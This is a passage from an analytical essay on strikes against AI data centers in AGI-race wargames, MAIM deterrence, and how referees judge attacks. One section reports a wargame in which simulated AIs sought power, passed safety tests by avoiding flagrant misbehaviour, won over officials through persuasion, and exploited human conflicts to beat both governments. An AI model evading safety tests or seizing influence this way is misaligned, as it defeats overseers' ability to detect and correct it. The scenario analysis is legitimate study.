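The facilitators of Intelligence Rising had the impression that many players saw cyber power as breaking fewer norms than hard power. They don't explain why, but the way people played suggests a reason. Hacking was routine and teams had been spying on each other since the first turn, so another cyber operation at the end, even a much more destructive one, continued what everyone was already doing. In most games, a missile strike had no such precedent.

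Teams could also keep hacking secret, since the rules let them reveal a cyber operation only to the facilitator. Some teams condemned others in public for what they did themselves in private, so they clearly cared about their reputations. An attacker can't hide a missile strike on a large building and has to defend it immediately to the other players, including those whose cooperation it may need.

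Other wargames show how uncertainty about the attacker helps the side that hacks. In three cyber wargames described in a report republished by The Republic of Agora (2025), players responded more slowly and tentatively when they were less sure that a government was behind an attack. The researchers think states use cyber operations because they cause this confusion. One player said the team needed to "stall for time, yet take forceful action". The games were not about AGI, but players kept asking whether they were at war. They would have had much less to debate after an open missile strike on their own territory.

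An action that breaks fewer norms isn't necessarily less dangerous. The facilitators noticed that a build-up of cyber power could destabilize a game more than a build-up of armed forces. They suggest that this is because armies grow in plain view, while a team can build cyber power in secret. Rivals had time to adjust to a larger army, but they might learn about a team's increased cyber power only after the team had used it to take their research.

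Officials and military officers might not draw the line between sabotage and physical attack where these players did. Most of the players came from AI research and policy or were training for it, and people with that background are more used to worrying about model theft than about bombing.

### What held some groups back

According to the facilitators, races more often ended in negotiations when players portrayed the leaders of China and the United States realistically, although the talks usually started too late to satisfy both sides. The facilitators themselves judged what counted as realistic, but if they are right, some of the violence in these games came from players who were less constrained than a real head of government would be.

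Concern about the dangers of AI moderated participants' behaviour in RAND's exercise, inclining them towards an understanding with China. The effect was weaker in Intelligence Rising. At least one player championed AI safety in almost every game, sometimes only from halfway through, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe in their preprint as helpful but no guarantee of a good ending. Games went better when states coordinated, or when players paused development before AGI to check that it was safe. The facilitators concede that such pauses are perhaps less realistic.

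Some restraint may have been accidental, because an attack uses at least one of a team's two policy actions. The American team often focused on domestic politics, and in the turns before a presidential election it sometimes used its actions only to improve its party's chances, which left none for attacking a rival's data centers.

Teams could also have held back if they doubted that force would help, as the facilitators came to doubt. They write that military conflict "never improves endgame scenarios". It destroyed computing capacity, the world lost AI researchers and safety work, and the survivors had a strong reason to deploy quickly in the confusion. A player deciding whether to attack would have to weigh those harms against the chance of stopping the rival, but the facilitators don't report any player doing so before ordering an attack.

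## The strategic argument for attacking compute, and its critics

Some strategists who have weighed those harms and benefits conclude that a state should at least threaten to attack. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called in TIME for an international halt to frontier AI development. He wrote that countries that signed the agreement should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if someone outside it broke the halt. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), each state threatens its rivals' AI projects to protect itself, with no need for an agreement.

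That paper appeared in March 2025, eight months after the last of the 43 Intelligence Rising games, so players who attacked in those games can't have got the idea from it. Players in later exercises, many of whom follow AI policy closely, may well have read it.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. The name echoes the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. MAIM is about superintelligence, a step beyond AGI.

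If only one state had superintelligence, it could invent weapons faster than anyone else could copy them, and its rivals couldn't rely on a promise to use this power peacefully. If it lost control of its AI, they would be in danger too. A rival therefore has reason to fear the project whether it succeeds or fails, and Hendrycks and his co-authors predict that "states will act to disable threatening AI projects" before anyone finishes one. The argument combines the fears of permanent domination and of a careless leader, both of which Intelligence Rising's facilitators attributed to runners-up.

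In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer critics who doubt that anyone could gain a decisive lead when the United States and China are probably only months apart. They worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. A country that automated its research first, they argue, might turn a lead of months into one that nobody could close. They also think the threat of sabotage is realistic for now, because security at most AI labs is lax and the data centers are too big and hot to put underground easily.

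The proposed escalation ladder starts with covert sabotage, rises to physical attacks on data centers, and ends in wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique of the proposal, gives two reasons for escalating gradually: the rival gets a chance to back down, and the attacker finds out whether milder steps are enough. Ideally, the threat alone deters the rival. Under MAIM a state acts first to stop a project, whereas under MAD it would have retaliated after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to US action against Iran's nuclear program.

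MAIM's proponents think these threats need further measures to be stable. Governments would tell each other which projects they considered intolerable and how they might respond. They would build data centers far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer civilians, and develop better ways to sabotage AI projects. Espionage, and later inspections, would help them tell a dangerous project from one that runs consumer services. Hendrycks and Khoja hope this would hold off the most destabilizing projects for some years, until states could agree on something easier to verify.

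States should also avoid fortifying their AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which gives deterrence qualified support, explains that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain. But a government that limited its defenses for this reason would leave its most valuable technology exposed to its main enemy. The US government would also have to persuade several private companies to do the same.

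### When RAND expects a state to attack

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine when a state would find it worthwhile to use force now because it expects a rival to become more dangerous later. In their framework, this depends on the expected shift in power, how well the attack would work, what the attacker would lose by it, and whether its leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Conflict here includes extortion, such as extreme demands from a rival that has grown stronger but never invades.

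They expect the risk to be highest when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first country's lead to last. Leaders must also believe that force can stop a rival from gaining these advantages without setting off a general war that would ruin them anyway. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, a state that is behind has time to catch up and less reason to risk an attack. In *Import AI 430*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, points out that teaching politicians how powerful AI may become could make them more willing to attack (Clark, 2025).

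Burdette and Demelash work through three scenarios and judge war unlikely. They think it is more likely when a state wants to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than when it wants to prevent a rival from getting one. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising, however, mostly recall attacks by the runner-up, perhaps partly because the game usually ends at deployment, before a winner has a monopoly to defend.

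A runner-up might also have good reasons not to attack. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, gives two in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). China's leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, expecting to steal some of the research and put it to better use. A strike could then destroy work they hoped to copy. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. Neither reason applies if the game's rules end the contest when one side reaches AGI, or if the players assume that the contest is over at that point.

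### Putting numbers on the decision

A simple expected-value test shows how these beliefs combine. Let A be the chance that the rival gains a decisive advantage if nobody interferes, and B the loss to the other state if it does. Let e be the fraction by which an attack lowers A, and R the expected cost of retaliation. A state that does nothing expects to lose A × B. A state that attacks expects to lose (1 − e) × A × B, plus R. Attacking is the better choice only if

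e × A × B > R

Suppose that A is 0.5, B is 100 and R is 20. The units don't matter as long as B and R use the same ones, and the numbers are only an illustration. Doing nothing costs 50 on average. An attack adds 20 in retaliation, so it has to remove more than 20 of those 50 points, which means that e must exceed 0.4. Changing e alone reverses the decision:

| Effect of the attack (e) | Rival's remaining chance | Expected loss, with retaliation | Compared with doing nothing |
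|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 60 | 10 worse |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 50 | No difference |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 40 | 10 better |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 30 | 20 better |

Two advisers who agree on the danger, the stakes and the likely retaliation could still give opposite advice if one thinks a strike would cut the rival's chances by a fifth and the other thinks it would cut them by three fifths. In a game, the referee decides which estimate is right, but a real government would find out only after the strike.

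The size of B helps explain why people who expect superintelligence soon can find the argument hard to resist. If B is 1,000 and nothing else changes, e only has to exceed 0.04, so a player who believes that second place means permanent subjugation could order a strike that will almost certainly fail and still pass the test. But a player who raises B that far should also reconsider R. An R of 20 might stand for a one-in-five chance of a war whose harm is rated at 100. If the war would be as bad as losing the race, its harm is also 1,000, so R becomes 200 and e must again exceed 0.4. If such a war were certain, R would be 1,000 and no strike could pass the test.

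People who study war also disagree about B. James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the same volume as Mueller, argues that AGI would not let a country safely conquer a rival with well-organized nuclear forces. The rival could also answer threats by raising the risk of nuclear war. If so, coming second would hurt a country but not end its independence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state with superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. As Mueller stresses, predicting an attack depends less on who is right than on whom a country's leaders believe.

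The test treats the rival's advantage as something that either happens or doesn't, but an attack may only delay it. If the attacker can't use the delay to catch up or reach an agreement, it suffers retaliation and still loses.

Nobody knows any of the four values precisely. If A could be anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75, the e needed to justify an attack ranges from about 0.27 to 0.8. A government could wait for better intelligence, but the test doesn't account for the benefit of waiting or the harm of waiting too long.

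The test also compares an attack only with doing nothing. In the example, a missile strike with an e of 0.6 leaves the attacker 10 points better off. If the attacker instead uses a hacking operation that is half as effective but loses only 2 points to retaliation, it ends up 13 points better off. The strike passes the test even though hacking is the better choice, and negotiation might be better than both.

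Finally, the test counts only the attacker's losses, leaving out people killed in the rival's data centers and damage to countries outside the race. Mueller notes that a preemptive war, against an enemy who is about to strike, may be legal, but a preventive one usually is not. Training an AI model isn't a military strike, so an attack on a data center looks preventive. Hendrycks and Khoja disagree, arguing that a state could consider a bid for total dominance through superintelligence an act of war, which would make sabotage a form of self-defense.

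### Objections and replies

A government can use any of this reasoning only if it knows how close its rival is to success. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that it often won't know this. Spies and satellites can track chips and data centers, but better algorithms are much harder to detect. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model that had needed far less hardware than leading American ones. Arnold also expects progress to come in spurts and to be spread across many labs, several with more than one site.

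Overestimating or underestimating a rival's progress could be disastrous. In Arnold's example, China stockpiles chips for a national cloud service, American analysts mistake this for a dash to superintelligence, and the United States sabotages a harmless project. Or the analysts miss a new model design, and the United States does nothing until it is too late. Each side knows that the other might attack because of a false alarm, which gives both a reason to attack first.

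Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They think deterrence would push states towards inspections, which would reduce the problem. MIRI considers this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat but can get them only if the threat already works. The state could instead demand inspections by threatening something other than the AI project, which MIRI likens to blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that MAIM didn't create the uncertainty, but a policy of attacking rivals that get too close to superintelligence makes it more dangerous to misjudge their progress.

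Even if governments knew exactly what their rivals were doing, they would have to decide what justified an attack. Hendrycks's example of a red line is a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. He and Khoja say that in most projections such a fleet would take months or years to produce superintelligence, long enough for rivals to respond. MIRI thinks this leaves almost no margin for error. Automation increases gradually, so a country can move towards the line in steps too small to justify a war. Developers can also approach it without aiming to automate research, because a model that is better at programming is probably better at AI research too. And they can extend a model's abilities after training it, in ways they didn't foresee.

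Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without precise red lines. They point out that American generals have indicated they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive, and no one has taken down the American power grid. They concede that a threshold as empty as "AGI" would deter nobody. Their example answers only part of the objection. Everyone would notice a national blackout, even if they disagreed about the right response, but a rival could easily miss the month when a company's research became fully automated. MIRI would rather draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating large amounts of compute, which outsiders can monitor. It admits that this would delay some of AI's benefits.

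The most serious charge against MAIM is that it could start the war it is meant to prevent. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr summarizes a critique he wrote with Mueller and Iskander Rehman, also of RAND. They doubt that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, though the number of targets depends on how widely a rival has dispersed its compute. They also think intelligence would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war. If both governments prepared to attack anyway, the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". In Mazarr's view, MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace rested on neither side being able to strike first and escape retaliation.

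Hendrycks and Khoja answer that critics shouldn't judge MAIM by the standards of MAD, because MAIM doesn't rely on retaliation. An AI project that keeps malfunctioning has failed, whoever is responsible. They also say that the race itself creates the pressure to attack, and that agreed steps are safer than improvised ones. The point about retaliation is most convincing for covert sabotage, because a victim that doesn't know who damaged its training run can't easily retaliate. But Mueller points out that attacks small enough to hide may also do less damage, and that no state could bomb American AI facilities anonymously. Switching from sabotage to missiles to raise e will therefore usually raise R as well.

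The threat might also make a rival go faster. Rehman and his colleagues note that a state that halts its program to avoid an attack loses about as much as it would in the attack. It might as well continue and hope to finish first. Mazarr adds that a country that reached superintelligence before the attack could then prevent it. If a threat or a limited strike makes a rival hurry, it raises the chance it was supposed to lower, and e becomes negative.

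Hendrycks and Khoja think that threats would be useful even against a rival determined to race. The rival would have to divert money from research to protection, and it might choose less dangerous methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it ignored every warning, other states would at least know its intentions. *Against racing to AGI* also predicts that deterrence would slow both sides down, but calls it implausible that deterrence could stop AI progress permanently.

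MIRI's essay offers a little evidence from tabletop exercises. Its author had often seen the American and Chinese sides covertly sabotage each other in the *AI 2027* exercise and in "Superintelligence Rising" (presumably Intelligence Rising), but both sides kept advancing, only more slowly. The author had never come across a scenario in which espionage, hacking or even physical strikes could halt AI development. This is one person's experience of an admittedly limited sample, and the referees' assumptions about sabotage would have shaped it. Still, if real sabotage also only slows a rival down, a state would need to threaten something worse to make the rival stop, such as attacks on targets outside the rival's AI industry. MIRI warns that such threats are much more likely to escalate.

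### Riding out the race

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose an alternative that relies less on threats. They argue that the United States should prepare to avoid disaster however the race goes, rather than try to win it or slow it down. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter the new military capabilities that AI gives its adversaries. They take their inspiration from the developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry between the superpowers.

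In the test's terms, resilience lowers e for anyone considering an attack on the United States. Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centers for the same reason. Defenses against AI-enabled weapons lower B for the United States if China gets ahead, so Washington would also have less reason to attack. Protecting data centers alone would not have that effect.

Resilience won't deter an attacker who has little to lose by attacking, however. If R is 1 instead of 20, e only has to exceed 0.02, and a hacker with a tiny chance of success may as well try. Mueller therefore combines protection with threats of retaliation, which raise R. He doubts that threatening a similar attack on the other side's AI industry would be enough, because a state that is losing the race might gladly accept the loss of its own data centers if the leader lost its data centers too. He also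 recommends reassurance. Washington could seek common ground with Beijing on AI risks and stop overselling AGI's military potential, although companies looking for investors have strong reasons to keep overselling it.

Mazarr proposes a similar approach, Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, while each watched the other closely and made sure not to fall decisively behind. He doesn't expect promises alone to overcome their mistrust. He is confident in the approach mainly because he forecasts that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, so that neither side ever faces a single moment of defeat.

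Mazarr and MAIM's proponents differ mainly over this forecast. If progress is gradual, a runner-up can adapt and has little to gain from a strike. If automated research can turn a small lead into an overwhelming one within months, a runner-up could lose even with all its data centers intact, and American defenses might not keep up with weapons designed by a superintelligence. They therefore give conflicting advice about hardening data centers. Mazarr favors it, while Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a race with heavily hardened data centers would cause panic.

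Hardening is also expensive, and a government has to pay for most of it before it knows whether anyone will attack. An attacker can target whatever is still unprotected, so half-finished defenses may achieve little. In the United States, private companies own most of what needs protecting, and Mueller expects them to resist the loss of efficiency unless someone convinces them the danger is real.

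## How referees decide whether an attack works

In a tabletop exercise, the referee decides in a few minutes, often with dice, whether an attack on a data center has worked. That ruling sets e, the fraction by which the attack cuts the rival's chance of winning. The same order to attack can therefore look shrewd in one session and disastrous in another, depending on the referee's choice of e.

### One attack, from order to result

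*A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a set of slides for people about to play Intelligence Rising, outlines the procedure. In each round, which lasts about half an hour, a team chooses two actions, at least one of them public, and assigns its "talent" (AI researchers) to projects. The game master (the referee) then rolls several six-sided dice, and a 5 or a 6 counts as a success. The slides don't specify how many dice an action earns or how many successes it needs.

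The players and game master of one online session later wrote a full account of one attack. All the teams had agreed to stop most research into more capable AI. Alphabet's player broke the agreement by openly researching human-level decision-making, the last step before AGI. China's player considered responding with anonymous cyberattacks, until the game master said in a private call that other countries would condone military force. The player then announced "rapid targeted offensive military action against Alphabet" and used 3 points of hard power on it, plus 7 points of cyber power to damage Alphabet's servers and block an American military response. China had been building up its cyber power since the first round and had far more of it than anyone else.

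The game master ruled that the attack hit Alphabet's headquarters in California, killed or scattered much of its talent and disrupted the work of those who remained. Alphabet rolled to attempt AGI with its one remaining point of talent and failed.

The participants don't mention a roll for the attack itself. The slides are consistent with the game master giving China one die for each point of hard power and requiring either one or two successes. The attack would have had a 70 percent chance of working if it needed one success and a 26 percent chance if it needed two.

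The effect on Alphabet is easier to work out, because a team rolls one die for each point of talent it puts into research, according to *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*. After the attack, Alphabet had one die and needed one success, which gave it a one-in-three chance of reaching AGI. If it could have rolled five dice before the attack, its chance would have been 87 percent, and the attack would have cut that by about three fifths. The strike would have been that effective entirely because of the decision that an attack on an office removes four points of talent.

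This was a physical attack on a company's researchers, and only the cyber operation targeted its computers. The basic rules make researchers a natural target, since talent determines how fast a team's research goes. A referee ruling on a bombed data center would have to decide how many researchers' worth of progress the lost chips represented, or use the separate compute mechanism that the designers added.

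Much of this happened in a hurry. The game master later wrote that dice should have determined whether Alphabet could hide its research from Washington, but that the move had come as a surprise. An American player had about two minutes to respond and had already used both of the team's actions. The player thought afterwards that the team could have blurted out an order to invade Alphabet and let the game master decide whether that was legal.

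### Formats without dice, and rules nobody has published

No one rules on whether an attack works in RAND's exercises, because participants only recommend actions and then hear a second briefing written in advance. Smith and colleagues explain that participants can question a subject expert and, at the end, reconsider their first recommendations in light of what happened. When participants doubt that something would work, no one settles the question. In all four runs of the scenario about rogue AI agents, they questioned whether the US government could shut down vulnerable machines on a large scale, and RAND listed this ability among the capabilities participants wanted. An Intelligence Rising team with the same doubt would have settled it by rolling dice. The drawback of RAND's approach is that participants never have to deal with an attack that went wrong.

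Public accounts of the AI Futures Project's exercise don't explain how a referee decides whether missiles get through, but they show that compute matters more directly than in the basic version of Intelligence Rising. One of the people who ran the game with the missile strikes said that AIs in OpenAI's data centers started as 20 percent of the world's AI population and at one point exceeded 50 percent. Destroying a data center in such a game directly shrinks its owner's workforce, so the referee doesn't have to invent a rule for converting lost compute into lost workers.

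At least one reader has asked the AI Futures Project to publish its rules. The organizers of the animal advocates' version in Warsaw have shared their materials. Intelligence Rising's developers once received a similar request. They offered introductory slides and explained that many of the rules were still changing and known only to them. Without the full rules, outsiders can't check whether a strike in the AI Futures Project's game or Intelligence Rising had a 20 or an 80 percent chance of success.

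Some players are frustrated too. One had played an AI Futures game of more than six hours and The Endgame, a 90-minute game discussed in *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*. In both, this player wished for a simulation that responded accurately to creative strategies, and felt limited by the game master's time "to make quick ad-hoc calls". The referee's workload makes the complaint believable. In Intelligence Rising, four teams with two actions each produce up to eight actions a round. Even if the referee spent the whole half hour on them, each would get less than four minutes, and players need some of that time to negotiate.

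### What a single roll has to cover

A real attack meant to stop a rival from reaching AGI could fail at several points, and a single roll has to stand for all of them:

1. Finding the right sites. The attacker has to know which data centers the project depends on, and a developer that rents from several cloud companies can change them.
2. Getting past the defenses. Some weapons malfunction, and the defender shoots down others.
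3. Causing lasting damage. A fire or a power cut may stop work for a while and leave most of the chips usable.
4. Preventing recovery. The owner will try to repair the site, buy new hardware or rent capacity elsewhere.
5. Dealing with surviving copies. Developers save copies of a model while they train it, so they may be able to resume from a recent one in another building.

If the attacker has an 80 percent chance at each of the five points, the chance of getting through all of them is 0.8 to the fifth power, or 33 percent, which is about the chance of rolling a 5 or a 6 on one die. At 95 percent per point it would be 77 percent, and at 60 percent only 8 percent. A referee who pictures a missile hitting a building will probably give the attack better odds than one who works through the five points.

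Breaking a plan into steps can make it seem less likely to succeed than it is. An attacker who needs only a six-month delay doesn't have to find every copy of the model, and partial success at one step may be enough. The list of steps is more useful to a referee as a set of questions than as a formula.

### Ten data centers and one die

The number of sites matters as much as the odds at each one. Suppose a rival has ten equally large data centers, and an attack on each has a 70 percent chance of destroying it, regardless of what happens at the others. The attacker destroys seven on average, but the chance of destroying all ten is under 3 percent (0.7^10).

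| Data centers destroyed | Chance, if each attack is 70% likely to succeed | Chance, if each is 90% likely to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 3% | 35% |
| At least nine | 15% | 74% |
| At least eight | 38% | 93% |
| At least seven | 65% | 99% |

A referee who settles an attack on ten data centers with one roll at 70 percent gives the attacker a 70 percent chance of destroying all ten. The average is seven destroyed, the same as with a separate 70 percent roll for each data center, but destroying all ten is about 25 times as likely. With separate rolls, the attacker would need a 93 percent chance at each data center to have even a 50 percent chance of destroying all ten.

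Whether the attacker needs to hit all ten sites depends on the rival. If a training run needs eight of the sites working together, losing three is enough to interrupt it. If the rival has nearly finished and can complete the work at any one site, the attack will almost certainly fail. Real campuses also differ enormously in size, so losing the largest could matter more than losing several others.

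The attacks aren't independent if a single factor affects them all. One air-defense network might protect every site, or one mistaken intelligence report might lead the attacker to bomb the wrong company. Suppose the defenses have an even chance of working, and each attack succeeds 45 percent of the time when they work and 95 percent when they don't. The attacker still destroys seven sites on average, but the chance of destroying all ten rises from 3 percent to 30 percent, and the chance of destroying fewer than five rises from 5 percent to 25 percent.

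If the referee rolls once for the whole attack, either every site survives or none does. That may be reasonable for two data centers in one city, but it is much less reasonable for a dozen spread across a continent, where the owner can also move work to the sites that survive.

### The last turn

A player who knows that the game is about to end can expect almost no retaliation for an attack if the victim has no turn left. This last-turn effect makes even a strike with a small chance of success look worthwhile.

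Long turns also leave out the repair period. Turns in Intelligence Rising last two years, so a data center that its owner could rebuild in one year would be running again before the next turn. If there is no next turn, a one-year delay may be enough for the attacker to prevent a rival's victory.

The same problem arises in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or cheat. Each may cooperate to protect future cooperation, but that reason disappears in a round both know is the last. In experiments, people often cooperate for most of the game and start cheating near the end.

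Even when a game continues after an attack, it may cover little of what follows. In the online session, the United States answered China's attack with strategic nuclear weapons. According to the game master's summary, the players didn't explore the aftermath in much detail and assumed that the rest of the world was relatively unaffected. A real president considering a strike could not count on a nuclear exchange ending as quickly as players can narrate one.

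According to its slides, a game of Intelligence Rising lasts four to six rounds, so players can't be sure which round will be the last. But they know when the session is due to finish, and they can often see that a team is about to deploy AGI. A designer could weaken the effect by ending the game at a random moment, or by announcing at the start that play will continue for two turns after the first deployment. Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't compare different endings, so the size of the effect is unknown.

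Some of the effect would also exist in a real crisis. A government that believed a rival's AGI would settle the contest permanently might see the weeks before deployment as its last chance to act. But it would still have cities and an economy to lose afterwards, and its leaders would have to wonder whether the AGI would really end the contest.

### Which way the designers lean

Intelligence Rising's designers wanted to warn people about racing, and that may make attacks look worse than they would be. TIME reports that their view of AGI is "baked into the game's rules". In one turn of the Paris session, no team put resources into safety research, and the moderator, Gruetzemacher, told the players that a catastrophe was a matter of time unless they collaborated. One team eventually deployed a model without being sure it was safe, and the model wiped out humanity. Gruetzemacher said he hoped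 players would leave with "a more visceral sense of how fast things can go catastrophically wrong".

A referee with that aim has a reason, perhaps an unconscious one, to let force backfire. Money is a less likely motive. In the preprint's statement of interests, Gruetzemacher and colleagues disclose that about half of the games were unpaid and that facilitators often waived their fee for others. The game now belongs to a charity that aims to raise awareness of AI's risks. CSER says the game is also meant to let decision-makers stress-test their assumptions. But players can't properly test whether a strike would work if the referee has already decided what lesson they should learn.

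The ruling that disruptions to the chip supply slow AI without stopping it could be an example. A runner-up that invades Taiwan under that ruling takes on all the risks of a war and gets only a delay. But the ruling is plausible, because chips already in data centers keep running. The facilitators haven't published how much they slowed research after a disruption. A 10 percent slowdown would make the invasion nearly pointless, while a 60 percent slowdown could let a runner-up win if it was close behind and had its own chips.

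Other features of the game encourage players to attack. In the early, unstructured version, the designers suggested that about one action in ten should be something the player thought had only a 10 percent chance of happening. Role-play is good for trying out unlikely moves, but a missile strike ordered for that reason isn't a sign that governments are inclined to launch one. The designers also sped up AI progress, partly to make the setting "more engaging and dramatic", a bias they point out to players after each game. Referees can enjoy a dramatic attack too. The game master of the online session called that session the most interesting and entertaining one since the game had moved online.

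The victory conditions may matter more than any of this. According to the slides, a team wins if it safely develops a transformative technology, or if one of its powers stays at least three points ahead of everyone else's for a full turn. In the online session, China was close to winning through cyber power. An American player recalled that the team therefore considered breaking the research agreement and let Alphabet pursue forbidden research, to keep China from winning and prolong the game. Alphabet went further than the Americans had approved, and China attacked, so the scoring rule helped to start the crisis. The same player had come to think that another team's victory was better than everyone losing, but was reluctant to act on that because it would spoil a competitive game.

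Research on wargames with AI players offers some support for this concern. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), language models played two nuclear powers in a border crisis. The models avoided war when they set their own goals, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the crisis escalated to nuclear strikes. The researchers did only a few runs of each version, and they don't know whether the goal explains why models escalated far more often in earlier studies. They also believe that wargames in general give human players a strong bias towards action that real governments don't share.

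Playing more games doesn't remove a bias that every game shares. League and Dawson compare this to weighing meat with the butcher's thumb on the scale, where a hundred weighings give a very precise wrong answer. They are writing about repeated runs of one AI model, but the point also applies to 43 games refereed by the same three people. The designers invite players to challenge rulings in the discussion after each game. A published list of those disagreements would show whether players more often thought the referee had been too lenient or too harsh toward attackers.

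### A wargame that calculates missile damage

Military analysts sometimes leave much less to the referee. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, designed a wargame about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2026 and played it 24 times. According to *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023), the designers based some rules on past campaigns and calculated others from the performance of weapons, including how many ballistic missiles it would take to cover an airfield. Players chose their strategies, but the same rules determined what a missile salvo destroyed in every game.

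This makes a result easier to dispute. Someone who thinks too many aircraft survived can find the assumption responsible, change it and play the game again. The CSIS report makes this somewhat harder because it omits many technical details for lack of space, though it invites readers to ask the project's leaders for them. A calculated result can still be wrong, particularly if a new weapon performs differently in war than in tests.

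The method would work for part of judging an attack on data centers, since analysts could estimate how many buildings the attack would disable and for how long. They would have much less evidence for estimating how long the lost compute would delay AGI, because nobody has built AGI and a better algorithm might make up for the missing chips. A referee would still have to judge the delay, but could start from a realistic estimate of the damage and tell players how uncertain the delay was.

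Referees could also test how much their own assumptions matter. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* points out that game masters can rerun a game with different starting conditions. If one group of teams learned that strikes usually work and a similar group learned that they usually fail, a difference in how often they attacked would show how much the referee's chosen odds affect the result. That would take many sessions, and people who can play a president convincingly are hard to assemble even once. League and Dawson favor AI players partly because AI players can complete hundreds of games in hours, although the results might tell us more about how the models behave than about how presidents would.

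## Attacks on data centers: game results and wartime evidence

The AI Futures Project game with the missile strikes ended with the AIs beating both China and the United States. This was the "Optimal China" variant, in which China's leaders were unusually competent and worried. The participants playing AI companies, the safety community and Europe tried to act as they expected the real ones to. Another participant played the AIs and drew their goals at random from a set that included good, bad and mixed ones.

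The AIs in this game wanted power but observed some ethical limits. American companies missed this because their safety tests mostly checked for flagrant misbehavior that these AIs would have avoided. The player who described the game thought AIs could take over by persuasion quite early, once everyone important had an AI adviser. The player also noticed that the AIs used any conflict between people to advance their own aims. During a power struggle inside one American company, physical control of the computers mattered because whoever had it could write the AIs' instructions.

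During the game, non-nuclear missiles destroyed data centers and with them much of the world's compute. Taiwan, the largest source of new AI chips, became even more important because a month of its production now made up a larger share of total compute. The player remarked that the same thing could happen without missiles if a much more efficient kind of AI needed a new type of chip.

The player wrote almost nothing else about the strikes. We don't know who fired the missiles or why, whose data centers they hit, how much compute survived, or how the referee reached the result. China had the clearest motive. But one of the people who ran the game said afterwards that China could have been bolder, which would be an odd remark about a team that had just bombed its rival's data centers. (The remark was partly about seeking a deal early on, so it doesn't rule China out.)

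It's also unclear whether the strikes helped the AIs win. The same player had seen the humans win easily in the earlier game, where the United States led a pause in AI development. But besides the missiles, the two games differed in which government was worried about AI and whether anyone paused. The strikes could have distracted both governments at a bad moment, or come after the AIs had already won over the people who mattered.

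### Why new chips matter more after an attack

Attacks on data centers make Taiwan's chip plants more important because new chips become a larger share of the world's remaining compute. Suppose the world has 100 units of compute and chip plants add 4 units a month, or 4 percent of the stock. If missiles destroy 60 units, the plants still make 4 units a month, but that is now 10 percent of the remaining 40. Whoever controls a month's output then controls two and a half times as large a share of the world's compute as before.

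At constant output, replacing the lost units takes 60 ÷ 4 = 15 months. Without the attack, the stock would have reached 160 units by then, so the attack sets the world back 15 months. If output grows by 5 percent a month, replacement takes just under a year, and the loss matters less as deliveries increase.

New chips also need data centers to house them. A site already under construction could take them, but building one gigawatt of capacity from scratch would take at least a year, judging by the sites Epoch AI has tracked. Fifteen months is therefore a reasonable estimate only if data center construction keeps pace with chip production and nobody attacks the data centers or chip plants again.

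Destroying 60 percent of the world's compute would also take a huge attack. Colossus 2, the largest campus in Epoch AI's data, holds less than 6 percent of the computing power that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025. An attacker would have to destroy the equivalent of eleven such campuses, and chipmakers have sold many more chips since. "Much of the world's compute" may have meant less than 60 percent in the game. Otherwise, the missiles must have hit many sites, or the game's compute must have been concentrated in far fewer places than today's.

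The people who ran the game assumed that a few developers would dominate. One of them estimated that the five largest groups of AIs in the game controlled about 90 percent of the world's compute, money and access to powerful people. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced real developers use less than half of the world's AI compute. But even a company with a fifth of the world's compute could spread it over dozens of sites, so we can't work out from the 90 percent estimate how many buildings the missiles had to hit.

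### When both sides lose compute

In a race, what a team has left matters less than what it has left compared with its rival. Suppose the leader starts with 70 of the world's 100 units and the runner-up with 30:

| What happens | Leader | Runner-up | Who has more |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 70 | 30 | Leader, 2.3 to 1 |
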